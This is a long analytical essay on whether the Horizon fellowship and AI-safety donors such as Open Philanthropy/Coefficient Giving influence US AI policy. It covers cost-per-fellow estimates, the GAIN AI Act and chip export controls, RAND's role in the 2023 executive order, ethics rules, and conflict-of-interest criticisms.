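The method cannot remove every difference between fellows and other finalists. If selectors chose people whose careers were about to advance quickly, or if hosts turned down the weaker finalists, the fellows would have done better even without the fellowship. The results may also not apply to AI policy. Machine learning engineers can earn far more in industry, so fewer of them might enter government without help. On the other hand, a rejected finalist who cares strongly about AI risk can apply to TechCongress or IAPS next. An agency could also keep a Presidential Management Fellow much more easily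 than a Horizon fellow.

An illustrative estimate shows why this matters to a donor. Suppose that Horizon pays 35 fellows $130,000 each for a year, that 90 per cent stay in policy, and that half of those who stay would have entered policy anyway:

35 × $130,000 = $4.55 million

35 × 90% × 50% ≈ 16 additional people

$4.55 million ÷ 15.75 ≈ $290,000 per additional person

The 35 is the size of the 2026 class and the $130,000 is a mid-level salary for 2027, so this is not the cost of an actual class. The half is a guess. Changing it gives very different answers:

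| Share of stayers who would have entered anyway | Additional people | Cost per additional person |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24 | $193,000 |
| 50% | 16 | $289,000 |
| 75% | 8 | $578,000 |
| 90% | 3 | $1.44 million |

The retention rate, which Horizon's published figures describe, affects the cost much less than the share of fellows who would have entered anyway. If that share were half, a fall in retention from 90 to 80 per cent would raise the cost only from $289,000 to $325,000.

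Replacing the guess with the study's result, a 30-percentage-point increase, would give 10.5 additional people among 35 fellows, at about $433,000 each. This assumes, in effect, that two-thirds of those who stayed would have entered anyway. The comparison is rough because the study counts only government jobs, while Horizon also counts think tanks.

Salaries are also only part of the cost. At the full $150,000 or so per mid-level fellow, the total rises to $5.25 million, or $333,000 per additional person if half would have entered anyway. This excludes recruitment, training and Horizon's own staff. If every fellow took a second one-year term, the salary bill would double.

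The fellowship looks better if fellows' work during the placement is counted. The estimate charges the whole cost to their later careers, as if that work were worth nothing. One fellow in the first class helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. A donor who values such work should subtract its value from the cost before dividing.

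If a former fellow fills a vacancy that another good engineer would have taken, the government has no more engineers than it would have had otherwise, and gains only the difference between the two candidates. The gain is larger if the post would have stayed empty or gone to someone without technical knowledge. If the fellow would have joined an agency two years later anyway, the fellowship adds only two years of service.

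Horizon could replace much of the guesswork by tracking its own unsuccessful finalists, as Linos and her colleagues did in their study. One class would be too small for a precise estimate. If 90 per cent of 35 fellows and 60 per cent of 35 finalists ended up in policy, the 30-point difference would have a margin of error of about 19 points. Four classes of that size would cut the margin to about ten.

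## Whether placed fellows change policy

A former fellow can spend years in government without altering a law, yet Horizon's critics often treat a placement as proof of influence.

One Horizon fellow, placed with the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did work "supporting export controls", according to a Horizon profile that the Washington Examiner quoted. The profile shows that she was there and worked on the subject, but it does not identify a bill or letter that would have been different without her. It also does not show that Horizon's donors wanted such a difference, which would need separate evidence from proof of her influence.

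| Claim about the fellow | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Was present | The host office and the dates of the placement |
| Worked on the subject | A description of the fellow's tasks, or dated documents |
| Changed a text or decision | Successive drafts or well-placed witnesses, and reason to think nobody else would have made the change |
| Changed it in the funder's favour | The funder's position, recorded beforehand, and what the office would otherwise have done |

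Most arguments about influence fail at the third claim. The member, senior aides, committee staff and the lawyers who draft for Congress all work on a bill, and lobbyists send in wording. A fellow may type a clause that the senator dictated. But a fellow may also change a senator's mind in an unrecorded conversation, so missing documents do not prove a lack of influence.

The fourth claim is hard to assess because funders do not have a position on every bill. Export controls on AI chips are an exception, since Muehlhauser counts them as progress.

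### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Washington Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no reply.

The newspaper reported that the fellow was in Banks's office while it was drafting letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's dealings with China. The letters came before the bill, and the article does not give the dates of the placement, so the fellow may have left before anyone began drafting the bill. A technology fellow in an office busy with chips plausibly worked on them, but this is an inference. The office's silence is not evidence either way, since congressional offices ignore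 many questions from reporters.

There is no public evidence that the fellow changed the text, and the bill has other plausible origins. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes it as an attempt to deal with President Trump's decision to allow exports of the H20, one of Nvidia's less powerful chips. Warren, a Democrat, joined Banks in submitting the proposal as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the Congressional Record (2025). Two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and American Compass, wrote to the Senate urging it to keep the amendment. Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) reported that Microsoft supported the proposal, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. A search for donors' influence on the bill would have to cover the outside groups as well as the fellow.

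The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, pressed Senate Republicans to drop the measure, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). In October the Senate passed the defence bill with the measure in it, by 77 votes to 20 (Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025)), but the House version did not include it. Banks reintroduced it as a separate bill on 6 November, with Warren, the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and the Republican Tom Cotton among the cosponsors. In early December congressional negotiators left it out of the final defence bill, and Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called the omission a victory for Nvidia.

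Part of the idea survived in January 2026, when the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on exporting the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to China. The department now decides licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to certify that there is enough supply in the United States. Senator Jim Banks told a conference in March that the department had "incorporated much of GAIN AI", according to his office's *Senator Banks Speaks at Hill and Valley Forum* (2026).

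Even if the fellow had written all of the GAIN AI Act, which the evidence contradicts, the result so far would be a certificate inside a rule that made it easier to sell strong chips to China. A funder who wanted to limit China's access would probably regret the rule, despite welcoming the certificate.

In April 2026 Banks and Warren introduced a stricter measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban exports of the most capable chips to adversaries and give Congress 30 days' notice before the government licensed other advanced chips for countries of concern, according to FDD Action (2026). By July, members of Congress were moving to put three export-control measures aimed at China into the next defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The last committee chair whose consent they needed agreed on 3 December, according to *US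 Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on Bloomberg's reporting. The ban would cover chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Days later Banks was still urging the Senate to pass it.

Banks has pursued chip controls for well over a year, against his own party's White House. This looks like his own conviction, although a fellow could have supplied facts that strengthened it. He also has public support. In a survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute, 57 per cent of respondents supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

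### RAND and the executive order of October 2023

RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI is better documented. This case is weaker evidence about fellows because it concerns a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, but the same four claims apply.

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due from the White House the following week. Biden signed the executive order on 30 October. Almost two years later, according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, a RAND spokesperson said that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers "did provide technical expertise and analysis to inform the EO" when policymakers asked. The two statements are compatible because Matheny had described RAND's work rather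 than his own.

How much RAND contributed is in dispute. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in a letter demanding documents from RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) that a RAND spokesperson had described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, whereas Politico had reported "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, on safety and security. Cruz is a hostile source, and the same letter accuses RAND of helping the government to censor social media.

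Cruz also claimed that the order captured all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to Congress that September. The table compares the recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) with the order as printed in the Federal Register (2023).

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters must report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Owners must report clusters; Commerce must propose rules making cloud companies report foreign customers' large training runs |
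| Developers of frontier models must protect them from theft | Developers must report how they protect them |
| Independent assessors must check frontier models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers must report the results of safety tests; no power to hold a model back |
| A safe harbour for companies and agencies to share safety problems | No safe harbour in the sections on model safety, infrastructure and weapons |
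| Makers of synthetic DNA must check their customers | A framework to encourage screening, including of customers |
| Makers must screen DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework, with no set length |

The order therefore deals with five of the six subjects, mostly in a weaker form. It often imposes a duty to report where Alstott wanted a duty to act. On synthetic DNA, it relies mainly on encouragement, backed by a condition that federally funded researchers buy from suppliers who follow the framework.

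The order's threshold for computing clusters was also looser than the 10,000 advanced chips Alstott suggested. The order set a capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which 10,000 chips could reach only if each performed 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, more than twice the peak speed of Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.

The closest match is the threshold for frontier models, which both texts set at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. Two groups are unlikely to have settled on that figure without contact, but the match does not show who gave it to whom. Alstott had worked on technology and national security at the White House before joining RAND. He testified 41 days before Biden signed the order, when officials must already have been drafting it. He could have been repeating a number circulating among them. RAND's admission is better evidence of a contribution than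 the resemblance between the texts.

RAND's researchers helped with the order, so a modest version of the third claim is true. Whether the order would have been much different without them depends on who else the White House could have asked, and it had its own experts.

One of those experts was Ben Buchanan, the Georgetown professor on an IPA assignment. Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that Matheny, then a White House official, had recruited him from CSET. Semafor later called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of Biden's chip restrictions. There is better evidence of where he worked, what he worked on and whether he influenced a decision than there is for the fellow in Banks's office. But Georgetown University paid his salary and the government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy apparently did not fund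 his White House work. It had supported him earlier by building CSET, the think tank where he led a project.

The content of the executive order fits Open Philanthropy's concern about catastrophic risks, but that does not mean Open Philanthropy changed what Matheny or his staff believed. In 2017, years before his first grant at RAND, Matheny told an effective altruism audience that even "fairly junior positions" in government could carry "incredible influence". A donor can still shift policy without persuading anybody, because its funding gives people who already agree with it more time, staff and access than others get.

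Whatever RAND achieved through the order did not last long. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and the White House (2025) formally told Congress that March. The Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed a rule in September 2024 to write the reporting requirements into regulation, but had not finalized it.

Trump's order of June 2026 brought back some similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asks companies to let the government examine advanced models for 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The review is voluntary and concentrates on cyberattacks. Perhaps the ideas behind the 2023 order survived among officials, or two very different administrations adopted similar measures because models had become more capable. If the second explanation is right, RAND deserves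 less credit or blame for the 2023 order.

### Dissenting fellows and lost battles

Some Horizon fellows have published essays against burdensome AI regulation and against the apocalyptic arguments that some effective altruists make. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism. The essays are stronger evidence than this anonymous description, because they were public and the fellows had little reason to invent a disagreement with people who might help their careers. They show that Horizon does not require fellows to agree with its largest donor, but they don't establish what the typical fellow thinks, and no published survey does either.

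The fellows' hosts are politically mixed, including congressional offices of both parties and think tanks as different as RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation. It would be hard to push one party's programme through them. However, a donor who cared about a single subject, such as chip exports, would want allies in both parties, so the mix is only weak evidence against an attempt to influence that subject.

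The federal government has also repeatedly made decisions that AI safety funders would probably dislike. It revoked Biden's order, dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill and relaxed controls on the H200. These decisions are good evidence that a network of fellows does not control AI policy. But fellows may still have some effect, since export rules might have become even looser without them and they may have succeeded on other issues.

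### What research on similar channels can add

No published study has measured the effect of Horizon's fellows on legislation. The fellowship study by Linos and colleagues followed careers and did not look at policy. Evaluations of science policy fellowships tend to rely on surveys of fellows and their hosts, who can describe what they did but cannot easily judge what would have happened without the fellowship. Hosts who enjoyed having free expert help are also likely to rate its effects generously.

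In the closest experiment, *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Max Crowley and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned congressional offices to receive or not receive organised help from researchers on child and family policy. Offices that received help came to value research more, and the bills they introduced made more use of it. A full-time fellow should have a larger effect than occasional contact with researchers. But child welfare attracts less corporate lobbying than AI chips do, and a bill can cite more research without proposing a different policy.

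*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort et al., 2021) reports a larger experiment, with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, that measured what governments did. Telling mayors about research on reminder letters for taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. The letters were cheap, within a mayor's power and unlikely to offend anyone. The result suggests that a fellow could get a neglected technical fix adopted, such as a better definition in a bill, but it provides little evidence about a contested export ban that needs approval from both chambers and the president.

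Research on congressional staff suggests that individual aides matter, though the evidence is less conclusive. *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the US House of Representatives* (Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan, 2017) found that offices which exchanged senior staff resembled each other in their votes and their effectiveness at passing legislation. Aides may carry habits and ideas from one office to the next, but they also tend to seek work with members they agree with, and statistical controls cannot fully rule out that explanation. Senior staff also have far more authority than someone on a one-year fellowship, so the finding applies better to a former fellow who has become a legislative director.

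Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019). They found that aides often misjudged what constituents wanted, and that the errors were larger among those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information. A fellow who knows the field could make an office less dependent on lobbyists for technical facts. But if the fellow mostly consults think tanks that share the fellow's funder, the office may replace one biased source with another.

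In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator generated 24 per cent less revenue after that senator left office, and the drop lasted. The lobbyists' knowledge had not changed when the senator left, so the drop shows how much of their value lay in access. A former fellow who moves to a think tank may have similar access to their old host. But the study measures what clients paid for access, not how often that access changed a law.

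The most relevant evidence on grants to think tanks concerns grants from company foundations. *Hall of Mirrors*, by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues (2021), examined comments on US federal regulations from 2003 to 2016. Shortly after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. Regulators' discussion of the final rule also resembled the company's comments more closely when recent grantees had commented.

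This study gives reason to think that a grant may have influence even with no conditions attached. It applies fairly well to RAND or CSET, which publish analysis for officials, and less well to a fellow whose work a senator directs. Coefficient also differs from a company that has filed a comment on a rule, because it has no such written position to compare its grantees' work with.

### Three explanations and a way to test them

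Suppose a senator's office takes on a fellow who favours export controls, and a year later the senator introduces a chip bill. The fellow may have persuaded the senator. The senator may have wanted such a bill from the start and picked the fellow for that reason. Or the senator may have had a long list of technology bills in mind, and the fellow provided the time and knowledge to write one.

The fellow would have changed the office's direction only by persuading the senator. If the senator had already chosen that direction, the fellow made little difference unless nobody else had time to do the work. The host's control over a fellow's work best fits the case in which nobody else had time, but it does not rule out persuasion, because a busy senator has to rely on the person who understands the subject.

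Horizon's matching process offers a way to separate the three. When a fellow has several offers, some offices narrowly miss out, and these runner-up offices are a much better comparison than offices that never showed an interest. If host offices went from two AI bills and letters a year to five, while runner-up offices went from two to four, the fellow's effect would be about one of the three extra bills or letters. The other two would reflect the offices' existing plans or a general rise in attention to AI.

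The comparison would still be biased, because fellows probably prefer offices that are about to do something important on AI. Horizon could reduce this bias by asking each fellow which offers they consider equally good and choosing among those at random. It would also have to check whether a runner-up office had hired someone else with the same skills, because the fellow's effect would then look smaller than if that office had left the post empty.

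To detect persuasion, researchers would need to record the positions of offices and fellows on a fixed list of AI questions before matching began. People who did not know which offices had a fellow would then rate each bill, letter and amendment. Host offices should do more of what they already favoured if fellows mainly add capacity, but move towards the fellows' recorded views if fellows persuade them. Testing for the funder's influence would require Coefficient to record its own positions at the same time and say where it has none. AAAS fellows could serve as a further comparison, since any effect of simply having a scientist in the office should also appear in their host offices.

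The main obstacle is the small number of placements. The Washington Examiner counted 15 in Congress. With 15 offices in each group, if 50 per cent of host offices and 30 per cent of runner-up offices introduced an AI bill within a year, the difference of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 34 points. Researchers would need around 90 offices in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large. Horizon alone would take many years to reach that number. Pooling its data with those of TechCongress and AAAS would be quicker, but the result would describe technology fellowships in general more than Horizon.

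In the meantime, studying individual bills closely could reveal more. Banks's office could clear up much of the GAIN AI question by giving the dates of the fellow's placement and saying who wrote the first draft. Outsiders cannot force the office to disclose this, because the Freedom of Information Act, which produced the documents about Buchanan, does not apply to Congress.

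## Conflicts of interest: the rules, the accusations and the replies

A fellow at the Commerce Department and a fellow in a senator's office are subject to quite different ethics laws, even if they work on the same chip controls and the same donor funds both salaries. Both sets of rules deal mainly with the fellow and the fellow's employer, but most accusations against Horizon concern its donors.

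### Which rules bind whom

The main conflict-of-interest law for the executive branch is Section 208 of the federal criminal code. It forbids employees to work on a specific matter, such as a contract or a rule for one industry, that would directly affect their own finances. The finances of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer count too. The law treats someone on an IPA assignment as an agency employee.

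A fellow on Horizon's payroll therefore could not help decide whether Horizon wins a government contract. But the law does not treat the investments of Horizon's donors as the fellow's own. If a foundation that supports Horizon held shares in an AI company, Section 208 alone would not stop the fellow from working on a rule that affected the company. Agency ethics officials can restrict the fellow's work under a separate impartiality regulation if a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt the fellow's fairness, but they would first have to find out who the donors are.

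Section 209 of Title 18 forbids executive branch employees to take outside pay for their government work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets the home employer keep paying a salary, so ordinary assignments are legal. This exception would not cover a donor who promised a fellow a bonus for finishing a regulation.

Neither section covers congressional staff. The House tells offices not to give fellows work that benefits their sponsor, and the Senate requires supervisors to report who pays the fellows. If Horizon pays, the supervisor presumably names Horizon and not its donors.

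Tax law limits lobbying by the organisations that supply the money. A public charity can choose a formula that lets it spend a set share of its budget on lobbying. For a charity that spends $5 million a year, roughly Horizon's level in 2024, the limit is:

(20% × $500,000) + (15% × $500,000) + (10% × $500,000) + (5% × $3.5 million) = $400,000

A private foundation such as Good Ventures pays a 20 per cent tax on anything it spends on lobbying, though it can give general support to a charity that lobbies. A social welfare organisation, whose donors get no tax deduction, can lobby without limit. Coefficient has one, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, grants its staff recommend can also come from a public charity, from donor-advised funds or from Good Ventures.

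The tax limits on lobbying probably do little to restrain placements. For tax purposes, lobbying means trying to influence legislation, and a fellow who drafts a bill at a senator's request is doing the senator's work. Advising an agency on a regulation does not count as lobbying.

Disclosure has larger gaps:

| Who discloses | What the public can see | What the public cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Large donors and every grant | Grants that the same advisers arrange through other bodies |
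| Public charity | Income, spending and grants to organisations | Donors' names |
| Sponsor of a donor-advised fund | Grants to each charity | Which client recommended a grant |
| Social welfare organisation | Income, spending and grants | Donors' names |
| Senate office | Who pays a fellow, and how much | Who funds the payer |
| House office | Nothing about fellows, when POGO checked | Who pays a fellow |
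| Federal agency | Senior officials' finances | Most junior employees' finances |

Up to 59 per cent of Horizon's listed funding came through organisations that run donor-advised funds. Horizon may well know who the original donors are, but an ethics official would have to ask Horizon for their names.

### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

The dispute about Horizon had a precedent. In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid two employees of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. One of them, Marc Aidinoff, was by then the office's chief of staff, as Winters (2022) noted in *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC. Schmidt now funds AI safety research through Schmidt Sciences.

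More than a dozen people in the office had been associates of Schmidt, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden's Science and Technology Office*. "Associate" is a loose category, so the two salaries are better evidence. The office had also tried to get Schmidt's foundation to pay for some of its staff, which alarmed the office's general counsel, Rachel Wallace. She later filed a whistleblower complaint, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. Schmidt was a heavy investor in AI companies while the office advised the president on technology.

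Politico returned to the subject that December. Schmidt was a main supporter of a Federation of American Scientists programme, and the Tech Transparency Project counted at least 24 fellows it had placed in government. The Washington Times (2022) reported more than two dozen federation-funded jobs in the White House alone, which looks like a misreading of the total for the whole government. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, then asked the science office for its communications with the federation and for details of anyone on an IPA assignment whose salary the federation paid. His letter mentioned only "one or more" federation fellows at the office.

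The story appealed to critics with little else in common. EPIC wants stricter regulation of technology companies, while House Republicans used the case against the Biden administration in a page titled *Biden's Science Office Indirectly Funded by Big Tech Foundation*.

The case against Schmidt is stronger than the one against Horizon because he personally had large investments in the industry and a lawyer inside the office objected at the time. In both cases, though, a charity stood between the donor and the staff. The two cases also share a charity, the Federation of American Scientists, which has received fellowship grants from Horizon.

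### What Politico reported about Horizon

An October 2023 Politico investigation by Brendan Bordelon made Horizon nationally known. Lazzaro (2023) summarised its findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were then working with Chuck Schumer as he led the Senate's work on AI, each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy who worked on AI or a related issue. Other fellows it funded were at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

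Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI. This is probably the most troubling detail in the investigation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed licensing in Senate testimony that May, and critics argue that licensing protects large companies from smaller rivals. Blumenthal had his own reasons to want such a system, but if the fellow still held OpenAI shares, that would be a more direct conflict of interest than anything in Horizon's accounts.

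Politico concluded more broadly that the fellows belonged to a network pushing Washington to concentrate on long-term risks, "a focus critics fear will divert Congress from more immediate rules". The table lists Politico's main claims and the replies.

| Claim | Reply from Horizon or Open Philanthropy | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy paid for the fellows | Open Philanthropy published the first grant and named the first class | The funding is well documented, though Horizon later had other donors |
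| Fellows worked on AI policy in offices that make it | Host offices decide what fellows do | Both are true |
| The funder had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic | Horizon takes no corporate money | The ties are real, but there is no known instruction from a company |
| Fellows turned Congress towards long-term risks | Horizon takes no policy positions and does not screen for ideology | This is an inference, with no known bill that a fellow redirected |

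Lazzaro's claim that Open Philanthropy was acting "covertly" is hard to reconcile with its public grant records. Its fellowship page stated that managing the long-term effects of technologies such as AI was among its top priorities and that US policy would shape those effects (Open Philanthropy). But a constituent meeting with an aide could not easily discover that the aide had an outside salary.

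Tim Stretton, who runs the congressional oversight work of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), called the arrangement itself a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner quoted him as saying, "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress." According to The New American, a conservative magazine, POGO believes fellows should not work on issues in which their backers have an interest.

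"Industry" is the wrong word for Horizon's known donors, although it fits the fellow from OpenAI better, but the principle applies either way. A host's control over a fellow's tasks is a good answer to the charge that donors give orders, but it doesn't settle whether the fellow's advice is impartial. The office wanted a fellow for their knowledge of AI, and the senator may not know enough about the subject to notice a slant.

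Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, also objected (The New American). She is known for testing commercial face-recognition systems for racial and gender bias, the kind of existing harm that the critics cited by Politico feared Congress would neglect.

A month later, Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's founder, described a looser relationship with the funder, telling The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy had been "excited about supporting a fellowship project on a trial basis". The worry about dependence remains, because the trial became a charity that relied on Good Ventures for almost all its first-year income.

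### Do the donors profit?

Critics often treat three complaints as one: that donors have money in AI companies, that they share an ideology, and that their concerns draw attention away from present harms. Each complaint needs different evidence and a different remedy.

The financial accusation has the most serious legal implications. Some of the ties are personal. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

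Kevin Bass (2026) made a much bigger claim in a September post on X. He wrote that Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and that the stock makes up most of its portfolio. He called for a congressional investigation. The figures are unverified, but the interest would be substantial if they are right. If Anthropic's value halved, the foundation would lose about $3.9 billion, nearly four times what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026.

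Even a large holding in Anthropic would not prove that the donors support policies for financial gain. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015 and launched CSET in 2019, before Anthropic was founded in 2021. The stock cannot explain why the donors took up the subject, though it could affect which policies they support now.

The policies that donors support are poor evidence of their motives. Export controls on chips may slow dangerous development in China, but they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so a sincere donor and a self-interested one could support the same bill. A better test is whether the donors fund work that would cost Anthropic money. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful models. She says that Coefficient refuses to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient might equally have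 judged the group ineffective. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has told Smith that "you don't necessarily want them [AI companies] regulating themselves".

Coefficient gave its most concrete reply on 22 October 2026. It plans to invest in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and, by default, give any shares it receives to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys mosquito nets. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures would normally keep a stake in these companies. The purpose is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work "credibly independent", according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Manifund reports that the investments could reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

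This is a real constraint, since Coefficient gives up the shares immediately. It does not obviously cover stock that Good Ventures or its founders already own, which was Bass's complaint, and "by default" allows exceptions. Coefficient also keeps an indirect interest, though a small one compared with owning the shares, because it has supported the malaria charity for 15 years and a successful AI investment could reduce what the charity needs from it later.

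Staff face tighter rules than donors do. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* forbids them to trade on confidential information or in companies on a restricted list. Anyone who investigates a grant must keep a list of relevant relationships, including those with partners, close friends, past employers and mentors, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, from telling the other approvers about the conflict to bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator from the case. The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards.

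The policy is sensible for a field in which many people know each other. But the lists are internal, so unsuccessful applicants cannot check whether the person who turned them down is close friends with a rival. The policy also applies only to Coefficient's team and not to the couple whose money the team gives away.

The accusation of a financial conflict of interest is stronger against organisations that assess AI companies than against fellows. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led work on that policy, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofit that might carry out the reviews.

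Bass alleged that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is already "on Anthropic's payroll". METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down other gifts to protect its impartiality. This rebuts the payroll claim but leaves open the narrower question of whether METR should take money from a foundation that owns shares in a company it tests.

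Other nonprofits have set different limits. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer checked, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

### Do the donors share an ideology?

The critics are mostly right about the facts here. Open Philanthropy wanted its first fellowship to enlarge a community that shared its long-term priorities. Berger celebrated the result in a 2024 post that The Chronicle of Philanthropy quoted, writing that without the organisation's grantees, "fewer people with AI experience would have been positioned to help" when ChatGPT made AI a political issue.

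Section 208 covers financial interests, so a shared belief is not a conflict of interest in law. A rule against donors with strong beliefs would also apply to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which sends health specialists to Congress because it cares about health. An official with no view on AI risk is not neutral either, since ignoring a risk also has consequences.

The remaining complaint is about unequal access. Funders from one school of thought can afford to put dozens of capable people in Washington, and their opponents may not be able to. This complaint is more persuasive from civil rights groups than from the industry, because the companies that oppose AI regulation have plenty of money.

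The fellows might also think more alike than Horizon intends. People hear about fellowships from friends and former colleagues, and Horizon's programme, which began with a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, may still draw many applicants from that circle. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey on the forum which found that about 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left. Yet Horizon had placed more fellows with Republican offices than with Democratic ones, so the fellows do not simply share the movement's party politics. They could still share its views on AI risk, and an anonymous survey of fellows and of rejected finalists would show whether they do.

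Coefficient conceded part of this criticism in an October 2025 post, which acknowledged that it controlled a concentrated share of AI safety funding and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots". Some of the most likely new donors, including Anthropic employees, already belong to the same circles as Coefficient. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.

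### Do long-term risks crowd out present harms?

Congress has limited time for hearings and limited attention, so time spent on whether AI could help make a biological weapon might leave less for examining discrimination in hiring or lending. This criticism is plausible, and it would matter even if the donors had nothing to gain.

Proving displacement would take an example, such as an office that dropped a civil rights bill after a fellow arrived. Lazzaro's account of Politico's findings does not include one. Displacement is also less likely when an outside funder pays the fellow, because the office gains working hours without having to choose between hiring an expert on biological weapons and an expert on discrimination.

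The executive order of October 2023 is some evidence against a strict trade-off. RAND contributed to its provisions on safety and security, but the order had separate sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. The first class of fellows also included a specialist in algorithmic fairness.

The funding leans heavily toward catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had given more than $580 million to build a field around AI's potential catastrophic risks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and most of Coefficient's AI work still focuses on them. A researcher who studies biased algorithms may therefore find it harder to get a Washington salary than one who studies biological weapons. Other foundations could correct this imbalance in career support by paying for fellows of their own, which would be a good idea even without proof that Congress had neglected anything.

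### The political attacks of 2025 and 2026

In 2023 the loudest critics worried that AI safety donors were helping technology companies. By 2026 many critics thought the donors were holding those companies back. The Washington Examiner moved toward this second criticism in 2025, when its investigation of Horizon presented export controls as an effective altruist cause.

A 2026 report from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claimed that a network centred on Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and had another $37.8 billion "publicly pledged", according to the New York Post. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a Pixel Envy blog post on the coverage, called the Post's account deceptive.

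The larger number is indeed misleading. It is identical to Transformer's estimate of what Anthropic's seven co-founders would give away if they kept their promises to donate 80 per cent of their wealth:

7 × $5.4 billion = $37.8 billion

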